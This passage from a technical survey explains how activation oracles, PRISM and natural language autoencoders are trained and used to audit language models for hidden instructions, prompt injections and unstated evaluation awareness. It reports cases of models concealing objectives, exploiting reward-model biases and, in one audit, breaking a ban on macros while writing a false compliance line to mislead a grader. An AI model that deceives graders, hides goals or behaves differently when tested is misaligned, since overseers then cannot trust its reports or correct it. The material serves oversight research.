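If this is right, an oracle trained on a deployed agent's own activations might become worst at reporting the operator's standing rules, including a covert sales goal, because those rules are present in every run. This goes well beyond the evidence, which covers five words and one base model. Bersia and Gaintseva also injected the activations at layer 18 of the oracle, much later than in the original recipe, and the effect may depend on that. For now, training on the unaltered model looks safer.

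### Testing for unstated evaluation awareness

A secret word stays the same in every conversation, but a model can also infer something from a particular prompt and act on it without mentioning it. An important example is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, it will look safer than it is.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching the model's reasoning for explicit remarks about being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute that cast doubt on this practice. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3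 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

To test an interpreter, one needs to know which prompts the model recognised as evaluations. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to an answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated. They first fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that do this. Further training largely removed remarks about evaluation from its reasoning while keeping the sign in its answers. When the system prompt identified it as one of these models, it added the sign to 99.7 percent of its answers on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and to 14.8 percent in real users' conversations. Adding a line to the system prompt saying that this was not an evaluation cut the rate to below 1 percent on every dataset they tried it on.

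They trained an oracle on the original Qwen model, so its training couldn't have taught it what the sign meant. They gave it activations recorded before the sign appeared and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They scored the oracle by AUC, the measure used for TaskTracker. Its best median over four datasets was 0.632, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

This is a weak result, made weaker because Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of 18 ways of asking and scoring on the same data. With the same best-of-18 selection, the original model reached 0.580 without any oracle training. In one of the two datasets where the oracle did better, the first word of the prompt gives away the sign almost perfectly. On a third dataset, the oracle did no better than chance. None of the other methods they tried was reliable either. The best linear probe reached a median of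 0.661, and the best readout from the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely vocabulary words, reached 0.717.

The blind spot that Bersia and Gaintseva found can't explain this, since the oracle learned from the unaltered model. A likelier cause is that the oracle read activations from one position at a time, and answers tend to improve with more positions. The sign is also an imperfect label, because it tracks well whether a question looks like an exam question, but not whether the model suspects that a harmful request is a test of its intentions. Still, the setting was easy in some ways, since the model relied on conspicuous cues and had a visible signal to produce, and the researchers knew exactly what to ask.

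### Why questions produce poor lists

An overseer of a real agent often won't know what to ask. With the office assistant, an overseer would have reason to ask "What must the assistant keep secret?" only if they suspected a prohibition, and "Which product is it promoting?" only if they suspected an injection. The strongest results above came from questions that already contained part of the answer, such as the existence of a secret word, a hidden instruction or a famous discovery. When Karvonen and colleagues asked an open question, they mostly learned the topic.

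An overseer could instead prepare a long checklist and ask the oracle every question on it. But this gives up much of the advantage over probes, since someone again has to think of each property in advance. Yes-or-no answers can also mislead. In one test of whether a model was flattering its user, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle did no better than chance, because oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to every question. The relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" still ranked the cases fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83, but an overseer would have to set a threshold for each question to use them.

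An overseer could instead ask for everything at once by requesting "List all the instructions the assistant is following," but neither system's training prepares an interpreter to answer this well. A typical LatentQA dialogue about a goal or a persona is built around one instruction, so the interpreter gets little practice at separating six that apply together. It also learns to reproduce one reference answer per question, and that answer may leave a lot out. In a sample that Pan and colleagues gave o1-preview to imitate, the instruction is to make the user reflect on mortality. One of the sample answers is that the assistant subtly encourages the user to explore meaningful topics, so an interpreter trained on answers like this can match the reference answer without mentioning death.

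A correct answer can also be incomplete. Bersia and Gaintseva trained models to conceal both "leaf" and "moon", then read them with oracles that had each been trained on a model concealing only one of the words. The oracle trained on the leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on the moon model did the reverse. An overseer who asked the first oracle for the hidden word and got "moon" would have a correct answer but no sign that "leaf" was missing. Filtering by agreement wouldn't help, because it removes doubtful answers but can't add missing ones. To learn to produce complete lists, an interpreter would need training examples with several active instructions and a score that penalizes each omission.

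## How PRISM is trained to list instructions

Gressel and colleagues built PRISM to list all of a model's active instructions, which question-answering interpreters rarely do. Their training data pairs activations with lists of several instructions, and a second training stage uses a score that drops for each instruction PRISM misses.

### The task and its two scores

Gressel and colleagues call the task *instruction set retrieval*. While a target model with fixed weights responds to a prompt, software records the residual stream at one layer for some of the response's tokens. The interpreter has to turn this record, the *snapshot*, into a list of instructions.

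The snapshot leaves out the model's activations at the prompt's tokens. Pan and colleagues did this for part of LatentQA's data to stop the interpreter from copying the instruction, and PRISM does it throughout. PRISM can therefore recover an instruction only if it left a trace at the tokens the model wrote. That trace may be just the response's wording, since an email that contains a date suggests an instruction to include one.

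A judge compares the interpreter's list with a *reference list* of the instructions that applied. The two lists can differ in length, because one bullet may combine two instructions and two bullets may repeat the same one. A bullet matches a reference instruction if the two have the same meaning, however they are worded. Gressel and colleagues define two scores:

coverage = reference instructions that match at least one bullet / all reference instructions

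hallucination rate = bullets that match no reference instruction / all bullets

The aim is high coverage with a low hallucination rate. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a long list of common instructions would raise coverage and a single bullet that is sure to be correct would keep the hallucination rate at zero.

In the office assistant example, the reference list would have five items: email the colleague, be polite, give the meeting date, keep the party secret and recommend the calendar product. Suppose an interpreter lists the first three and adds that the assistant must attach an agenda, which nobody asked for. Its coverage is 3/5 = 0.6 and its hallucination rate is 1/4 = 0.25. It misses the instructions to keep the party secret and recommend the product, which are the two an overseer would most want to know about.

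In practice, the scoring is more lenient than the formulas. The judge can give half marks, and it counts a bullet as a hallucination only if neither the prompt nor the response supports it. Gressel and colleagues limited hallucinations this way to allow for *latent instructions*, which nobody wrote down but which the model is clearly following. The assistant's innocent pretext for the meeting would be an example.

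### An interpreter that shares the target's weights

PRISM produces a list in four steps.

1. Qwen3.5-9B writes its response, and software stores the residual stream at layer 16 for the last 128 tokens.
2. A learned linear projection, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, converts each stored vector into a new vector of the same size.
3. The software rescales each new vector to match the length of the model's token *embeddings*, the vectors that normally stand for words at the model's input.
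4. The 128 rescaled vectors go at the start of the interpreter's input, where words would normally be. A fixed template that opens the assistant's turn follows, and the interpreter then writes its list one token at a time.

The projection addresses the mismatch between middle-layer vectors and word vectors that made Patchscopes and SelfIE brittle. LatentQA relies on its adapter alone to handle this mismatch, while PRISM also learns to translate the middle-layer vectors into the embedding space. The translated vectors need not correspond to actual words.

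The interpreter is Qwen3.5-9B itself with a LoRA adapter added. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced this kind of adapter as a cheap alternative to retraining a whole model. Much of a model's computation consists of multiplying a vector x by a large matrix of weights W. LoRA leaves W fixed and adds a correction:

output = W·x + (α/r)·B·A·x

Matrix A compresses x to r numbers, and matrix B expands the result to full size. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only A and B, which are small when r is small. PRISM uses r = 32 and α = 64. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096, A and B together hold 262,144 weights, 1.6 percent of W's total of about 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so before training the adapted model computes exactly what the original does. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices in their experiments, but PRISM also adapts the other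 main matrices in each layer.

Hu and colleagues also point out that one copy of a large model can serve many tasks if the operator swaps the adapters. PRISM likewise keeps one copy of Qwen in memory, switching the adapter off while Qwen writes its response and on while it writes the list. Training the interpreter changes only the projection and the adapter, so it can't alter the target model or its activations.

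Unlike the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained, PRISM receives no question. Gressel and colleagues left it out because its wording could affect the list. This also means an overseer doesn't have to know what to ask. The disadvantage is that the overseer can't ask follow-up questions, such as which product is meant when the list mentions promoting one without naming it.

### Where the reference lists come from

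The training set has about 280,000 records. About 72 percent of the prompts come from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations with an assistant. Another 28 percent come from IF-Multi-Constraints, in which each prompt combines several explicit requirements. The rest, less than 1 percent, come from IFEval, a set of prompts whose requirements a program can check. Gressel and colleagues reserved prompt injections and hidden objectives for testing, so the training set contains neither.

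Qwen3.5-9B wrote the reference lists. The researchers gave it each prompt as text and told it to list the explicit instructions and constraints without carrying them out. Rule-based filters then removed empty or malformed lists and near-duplicate prompts. The researchers also ran the target model once on each prompt to obtain a response and its snapshot. PRISM therefore learns to produce from activations roughly what the same model produces from the prompt's text.

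Gressel and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 records and judged 176 of the 180 bullets correct, three partly correct and one wrong. This is good evidence that the lists contain few false items, but little evidence that they are complete, because the annotator scored only the bullets that were there. The researchers acknowledge that the lists may leave out constraints another annotator would include. If Qwen tends to overlook a certain kind of instruction when it reads, training doesn't reward the interpreter for recovering it. The sampled lists were fairly short, averaging 3.6 bullets, whereas the main test examples have roughly five to seven constraints.

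Qwen was also told not to infer requirements that the prompt didn't state, so the training labels exclude inferred subgoals, even though instruction set retrieval is meant to recover those too. If the interpreter reported the assistant's pretext, the judge would probably find support for it in the email and not count it as a hallucination, but the bullet wouldn't increase coverage. Gressel and colleagues report that PRISM sometimes lists latent instructions, even though its training doesn't reward them.

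### Learning the format

The first stage is *supervised training*, in which the interpreter learns to reproduce the reference lists. At each position, it receives the snapshot and the reference list up to that point, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, known as *cross-entropy*, is

loss = −Σ log p(next reference token | snapshot, earlier reference tokens)

Training adjusts the projection and the adapter to reduce this sum. Gressel and colleagues went through the data three times in batches of 64, making about 13,000 adjustments.

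This trains the interpreter to write a well-formed list related to the activations, but cross-entropy is a poor measure of whether the list is right. It penalises valid rephrasings and reorderings. If the reference bullet begins "Mention the date" and the interpreter splits its probability evenly between "Mention" and "State", both valid, it incurs a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Five instructions can appear in 120 orders, so an interpreter that identified all five but could not predict their order would incur a further loss of ln 120, or about 4.8, over the whole list.

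Cross-entropy also doesn't distinguish between omissions, inventions and harmless rewordings, although an overseer would care a great deal about the difference. The loss at each position depends only on the probability the interpreter gives the reference token. If that probability is 0.6, the loss is 0.51 whether the other 0.4 goes to a harmless synonym, to ending the list early or to the first word of an invented instruction.

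Gressel and colleagues found, as expected, that the supervised interpreter's lists were fluent but could omit less prominent constraints, merge separate instructions or add plausible but unsupported ones. They therefore used this interpreter as the starting point for a second stage, which scores whole lists by their meaning.

### The reward

In the second stage, the interpreter writes its own lists and a judge scores them. The judge is Gemma-4-31B, a language model from a different family. It reads the prompt, the response and the reference list, none of which the interpreter receives as text. Its scores determine the reward:

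r = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination rate − length penalty

For a list of n bullets and a reference list of k instructions, the length penalty is

0.15 × max(0, n − 1.5k) + 0.15 × max(0, 0.5k − n)

The highest possible reward is 1. A list avoids the length penalty if it has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many bullets as the reference list. For a reference list of five instructions, that means three to seven bullets.

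The earlier four-bullet list for the office assistant covered three instructions and invented the agenda. It has an acceptable length, so

r = 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

Now suppose the interpreter writes a single bullet, "Write a polite email to a colleague." It covers two of the five instructions and invents nothing, but it is 1.5 bullets short of the lower limit:

r = 0.4 − 0 − 0.15 × (2.5 − 1) = 0.4 − 0.225 = 0.175

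Without the length penalty, this bullet would earn 0.4, not much less than the fuller list. The lower limit is meant to discourage short, safe summaries that merge everything into one statement. LatentQA and Activation Oracles produced such summaries when Gressel and colleagues tested them.

The upper limit discourages heavy padding but leaves a small incentive to pad within the limit. Because the hallucination rate is a share of all the bullets, an interpreter can lower it by restating true instructions. If the list with the invented agenda gained three paraphrases of its supported bullets, its hallucination rate would fall from 1/4 to 1/7 and its reward would rise from 0.5 to 0.54. One more paraphrase would put the list over the limit, and the penalty would reduce its reward to 0.475.

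The constants suit short lists better than long ones. During this stage the interpreter can write at most 144 tokens. With 20 reference instructions, it would need ten bullets to avoid the penalty, leaving about 14 tokens for each. An operator may give an agent dozens of rules, far more than this training rewards an interpreter for listing in full.

### Comparing six lists at a time

The interpreter learns from the reward through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model to solve mathematics problems. A reward of 0.5 may be excellent for a difficult snapshot but poor for an easy one, so it has to be judged relative to the snapshot. Older methods train a second network to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO instead has the model answer the same input several times and compares the answers' rewards, so it doesn't need the second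 network.

For each snapshot, PRISM's interpreter writes six lists. The researchers set its sampling to favour variety, so that the six differ. Each list then gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Training makes a list more probable if it is above the mean, where its advantage is positive, and less probable if it is below.

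The table shows an invented group of six lists for the office assistant. The mean reward is 0.562 and the standard deviation is 0.199.

| List | Coverage | Hallucination rate | Length penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, politeness, date and secrecy in four bullets | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 | +1.20 |
| The same four bullets and an invented agenda | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.720 | +0.80 |
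| Email, politeness and date in three bullets | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 | +0.19 |
| Email, politeness, date and secrecy spread over nine bullets | 0.8 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.575 | +0.07 |
| Email, politeness, date and an invented agenda | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.31 |
| One bullet, "Write a polite email to a colleague" | 0.4 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.175 | −1.95 |

The list that earned 0.5 becomes less probable here because most of the others earned more, but it would have become more probable in a group with lower scores.

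The second row shows a limitation of this form of GRPO. Every token in a list gets the same advantage, so the update makes the invented agenda more probable along with the four correct bullets. Training can discourage the agenda only because the list without it has a higher advantage, and it may take many such comparisons to do this reliably. The judge scores each bullet separately, but the reward combines those scores into one number before the update. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that rewards each step of a solution separately, which did better on its mathematics problems. Rewarding each bullet separately might help PRISM, although Gressel and colleagues don't report trying it.

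None of the six lists mentions the calendar product, so this group can't directly teach the interpreter to report it. Reinforcement can only favour what the interpreter already writes at least occasionally. The results in *DeepSeekMath* are consistent with this. GRPO improved the accuracy of the majority answer from several attempts, but not the chance that at least one attempt was correct. The method seemed to make the model more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. If that holds for PRISM, the second stage mainly makes the interpreter more consistent at reporting instructions it could already read from the activations.

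Six lists is a small group, whereas *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often needs many answers because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others. With only six lists, one unusually bad list can shift the mean considerably. In the table, removing the single-bullet list would raise the mean from 0.562 to 0.639, and the three-bullet list would then have a negative advantage.

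Gressel and colleagues skip groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.05, because nearly equal rewards are weak evidence of which list is better. Dividing by a very small standard deviation would also turn trivial differences into large advantages. They also skip groups with a mean reward above 0.95, where there is little left to improve, and choose training examples by past reward to concentrate on the harder ones.

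The full loss for a group is

loss = −(1/6) Σ advantage × log p(list | snapshot) + 0.05 × KL

In practice, the researchers adjust the log-probabilities for length, so that a long list doesn't count for more simply because it has more tokens. The KL term measures how far the interpreter has moved from its supervised version, and it discourages the interpreter from drifting into odd text that happens to please the judge. For each token, the estimate is

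KL ≈ q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

where p is the token's current probability and q its probability under the supervised version. The estimate is zero when the two agree. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, it is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19, which adds about 0.01 to the loss after multiplication by 0.05.

As another safeguard, the version of GRPO in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides each answer's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it, and limits how much a large change in this ratio can contribute to the loss. PRISM's published loss has no such limit, but this makes little difference if the interpreter updates only once after writing each group of answers, because the ratio is still 1 at that update.

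In this stage, Gressel and colleagues set the adapter's learning rate to half its earlier value and the projection's to one-sixtieth. The translation from activations to embeddings therefore probably changes little, and most of the learning is likely to be in how the interpreter uses the translated vectors.

### Why an omission costs more than an invention

The reward gives coverage a weight of 1 and the hallucination rate a weight of 0.4. Gressel and colleagues argue that missing a covert instruction is a silent failure, because an overseer cannot tell from the list that anything is missing. An auditor can at least see an invented instruction in the list and question it.

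These weights affect how readily the interpreter should guess. Suppose it has listed four of the five instructions correctly and is considering a fifth bullet. If the guess is right, the reward rises from 0.8 to 1. If the guess is wrong and unsupported, the reward falls to 0.72. Adding the bullet therefore raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being right is above 0.08/0.28, or about 29 percent. With equal weights, the threshold would be 50 percent. The true threshold may be below 29 percent, because the judge doesn't count a bullet as a hallucination if it names the right kind of constraint but gets the details wrong.

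An overseer should therefore not assume that the interpreter assigns every bullet a probability above 50%. This bias seems sensible for a tool meant to raise suspicions that someone then checks, but it is less suitable if the list is the only evidence against an agent.

The argument that inventions are visible is only partly convincing, because an auditor who sees an invented bullet may not be able to tell that it is invented. If PRISM invented an instruction to attach an agenda, the auditor could search the prompt and find no such instruction. The same search would be much weaker evidence against an invented secret aim to promote the calendar product, because a model can adopt goals that nobody wrote down. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that an invented instruction can falsely suggest a hidden goal, and they recommend that a person review the lists or look for other evidence in high-stakes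 cases.

The weighting also does less for covert instructions than the argument implies, because coverage counts every instruction equally. In the table, the list with the highest advantage omits the planted recommendation. A list that reported the recommendation but left out politeness would have earned the same 0.8, even though omitting the recommendation would hide an attack and omitting politeness would hardly matter.

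The training prompts contain no deliberate examples of such attacks, so weighting them more heavily would have had no effect. The interpreter learns to avoid omissions from ordinary requests, such as a word limit or a required tone. Injections and hidden objectives first appear in testing, so the interpreter's value for detecting covert instructions depends on whether this training carries over to them.

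## Natural language autoencoders in model audits

PRISM's training depends on lists of instructions, so someone must decide beforehand what kind of thing the interpreter should report. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method that needs no such lists. The method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains one copy of the target model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from those words. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain a good deal of information about the activation.

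The pair is called a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, and here the compressed form is a few short passages of English.

### From an activation to text and back

The copy that writes the text, the *verbalizer*, is an interpreter like PRISM. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector, with one placeholder that the software replaces with the activation. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, keeps only the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the description as input and converts its own activation at the last token into a prediction of the original activation.

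The software rescales every activation to a length of 1, and training then minimises

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The researchers report progress as the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − mean activation‖²

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always predicted the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

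The reconstructor learns by regression to predict the activation from the text. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement (GRPO, in the versions for open models), and its reward is higher the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation.

The loss doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and guesses what a language model would be attending to where the passage stops. This brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style of the summaries. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowers the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor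 seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning.

Claude's guesses influence what the explanations look like, so the method isn't entirely free of labels. But nobody has to list any instructions, and most of the training text doesn't come from conversations.

A drawback of NLAs is that they may omit instructions. PRISM loses reward for every instruction it misses, whereas an NLA loses reward for an omission only if it makes the activation being described harder to rebuild. If the ban on mentioning the surprise party contributes little to the office assistant's activation at some token, the verbalizer gains little reward by mentioning the ban there. However, an NLA can describe things that no list of instructions would contain, such as a guess about who the user is.

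### Uses before release

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a prompt containing the word "vodka". But the NLA explanations already mentioned Russian at earlier tokens, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. Someone using an activation oracle would have had to think to ask about the user's native language.

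In another case, a task given to Mythos Preview forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The explanations described the false line as a way to mislead a presumed grader. The model wrote none of this reasoning down. An overseer could have found the macro and the false line by reading the script, so the explanations mainly added a motive. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a similar finding from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

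A motive like this is hard to verify, but the reconstructor offers one way to test it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 two conflicting aims. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. At the end of the formula, the NLA's explanations mentioned that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation h at that token:

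Δ = reconstruction of edited text − reconstruction of original text

new activation = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change to the activation. This is evidence that information about the reward at that token affects which aim the model follows.

This result is weaker evidence that the explanation correctly described what was there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the added vector conveys the edited message, so the model may simply react as if its prompt had included a penalty for even numbers. The behaviour is also fragile and doesn't seem to occur through Claude's public API.

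### The auditing game

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, and auditors who haven't been told about it try to find it. The researchers know the right answer in advance, which nobody does in a real audit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier work. Its training text included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. In these documents, the study found that all reward models share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. The model's underlying motive was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

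The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the model and use various tools. To win, it had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases, not just find the habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data won between 12 and 15 percent of the time with an NLA, and less than 3 percent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The main alternative was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a weighted sum of learned directions that researchers then label.

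In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA across the response, and found explanations that described the habit as a known bias of reward models. These explanations appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. No prompt contained this objective, so an overseer would not have found it by reading the prompts.

The NLA had some advantages, however. Its own training text did not include the invented documents, but both of its halves started as copies of the misaligned model, so they began with whatever that model had learned about the fictitious study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA brought out this knowledge. That is useful for finding out what a model has learned, but it means that an explanation may come partly from information stored in the verbalizer's weights and not from the activation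 it is given.

The researchers also chose which layer to read based on earlier work, which had located a relevant feature in a layer just before the model's midpoint. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the depth used in their general evaluations, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the earlier rubric had undervalued. They checked the new rubric against 22 reports that they had graded by hand. The change seems reasonable, but it probably helped auditors with an NLA more than the others.

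NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found. They also did not help auditors who could search only the original training text, because those auditors often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately.

A win rate of 12 to 15 percent is still low. If an overseer ran ten independent audits with a 13 percent chance of success each, at least one would succeed about 75 percent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But most of the ten reports would miss the real motive, and the overseer would need another way to tell which one was right.

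### Unstated suspicion of a test

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not express. For each transcript, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated an explanation for each, and had a grader decide whether the explanation referred to a test. They flagged the transcript if at least one explanation did.

According to Anthropic, this method flagged 16 percent of transcripts from a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The model didn't mention a test in any of them. The method also flagged 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but less than 1 percent of real conversations on claude.ai.

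Each transcript has 50 explanations, so even rare errors could produce many false alarms. If each explanation wrongly refers to a test with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of flagging an ordinary transcript is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰. Keeping this below 1 percent requires p to be below about one in 5,000. The NLA therefore rarely produces false references to tests on ordinary conversations, though it may do so more often when the text resembles an exam. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

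Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the share of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share. Making the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged, though several differences were within noise.

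Šekrst and Geld accept these results as evidence that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but they object that it need not be a belief about being tested, because a state that tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. Some of the explanations fit their reading, such as one that described a task as consistent with SWE-bench's format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no visible marker of the model's belief, such as the one Donnelly and colleagues trained their model to show, so the percentages can't be converted into a rate of correct detection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare sets of conditions.

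If the NLA doesn't flag a transcript, that is weak evidence that the model suspected nothing. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. The model openly stated suspicion in more of these transcripts than the NLA flagged. The researchers attribute this partly to sampling only 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long, but the NLA's explanations showed no sign of suspicion even for tokens right next to such a statement.

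### How a good reconstruction can contain false claims

The explanations often contain invented details. When Opus 4.6 processed the first line of a couplet about a carrot, one explanation included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore look for recurring themes in the explanations and seek independent evidence before trusting an explanation.

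In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge split each explanation into claims and compared them with the text that the target model had read. It found that the text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims. These figures may overstate the error rate, because a true claim about what the model was planning might have no support in the text. But some claims were plainly wrong. When a text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation gave three other names.

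The same explanations were still informative enough for a judge that saw only the explanation to pick out the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs with the standard method, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. In Anthropic's Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat.

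Šekrst and Geld explain this combination by arguing that the reconstructor needs a text that identifies the activation it has to rebuild, and a text can do that without describing the activation correctly.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the two abilities separately on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader, scoring any account of an activation h by how closely its reconstruction pointed in the same direction:

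score = cos(reconstruction of the account, h)

First, he compared the NLA's explanation for each of 40 conversations with explanations for eight other conversations. The right explanation scored higher in all 320 comparisons. He then had another language model alter one claim in each explanation, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". Across 35 conversations, the original scored higher than the altered versions only 60.2 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval runs from 47.1 to 72.8 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

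The training objective makes this result unsurprising. The loss compares one rebuilt activation with one original and never asks the text to rule out a competing account of the same activation. Two texts that differ by one word also produce nearly the same reconstruction. For vectors of length 1, the squared error depends only on the angle θ between them:

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

We can apply this formula to Denamganaï's measurements. The reconstructor already missed the true activation by about 22 degrees. A single false claim increased that error by an average of 0.06 degrees, and an explanation of a different conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

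| Text given to the reconstructor | Approximate angle | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original explanation | 22° | 0.1456 |
| One claim made false | 22.06° | 0.1464 |
| Explanation of another conversation | 45.86° | 0.607 |

Training therefore strongly discourages the verbalizer from describing the wrong conversation but barely penalizes a wrong word. Light paraphrases that preserved every claim added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as a false claim did, so the reward would usually favour a false account in the verbalizer's normal wording over a true account in different words.

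This could be a serious weakness for recovering instructions, which often depend on one word. "Reveal the party" and "do not reveal the party" have the same theme, as do recommendations for two rival calendar products. Denamganaï did not test instructions, so we don't yet know how often NLAs make such mistakes with them.

His test is also small. It covers one trained NLA, one token per conversation, and only claims that can be checked against the conversation. The NLA might do better or worse on claims about a model's plans and intentions. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original explanations were true. Lek and colleagues found no support in the text for 93 percent of the claims from Anthropic's Qwen2.5-7B NLA, so many of the original claims may have been as false as the altered ones. Even a perfect reader would have no reason to prefer the original in those cases, which would push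 the result towards 50 percent. However, the stand-in reader had an advantage over a human overseer, because it could compare each account with the real activation.

### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues tried to improve the reconstruction reward itself. They point out that even an ideal reconstructor can make only one prediction for each text, so some useful information doesn't increase the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The text "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But if the reconstructor then predicts "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2, which is the same as with no text.

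Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the verbalizer's text and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" is now enough to identify "right". The verbalizer's reward is the sum of how much its text helps at many noise levels. The table compares Flow-NLA with NLAs that the same researchers trained in the standard way. The last two columns show how often a judge that saw only the explanation correctly answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense.

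| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA | Correct answers, standard | Correct answers, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's explanations contained fewer unsupported claims and fewer writing defects, and were about as informative about the text. For two of the three models, they were slightly less useful for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most of their claims still had no support in the text, and the new reward does not penalise such claims directly.

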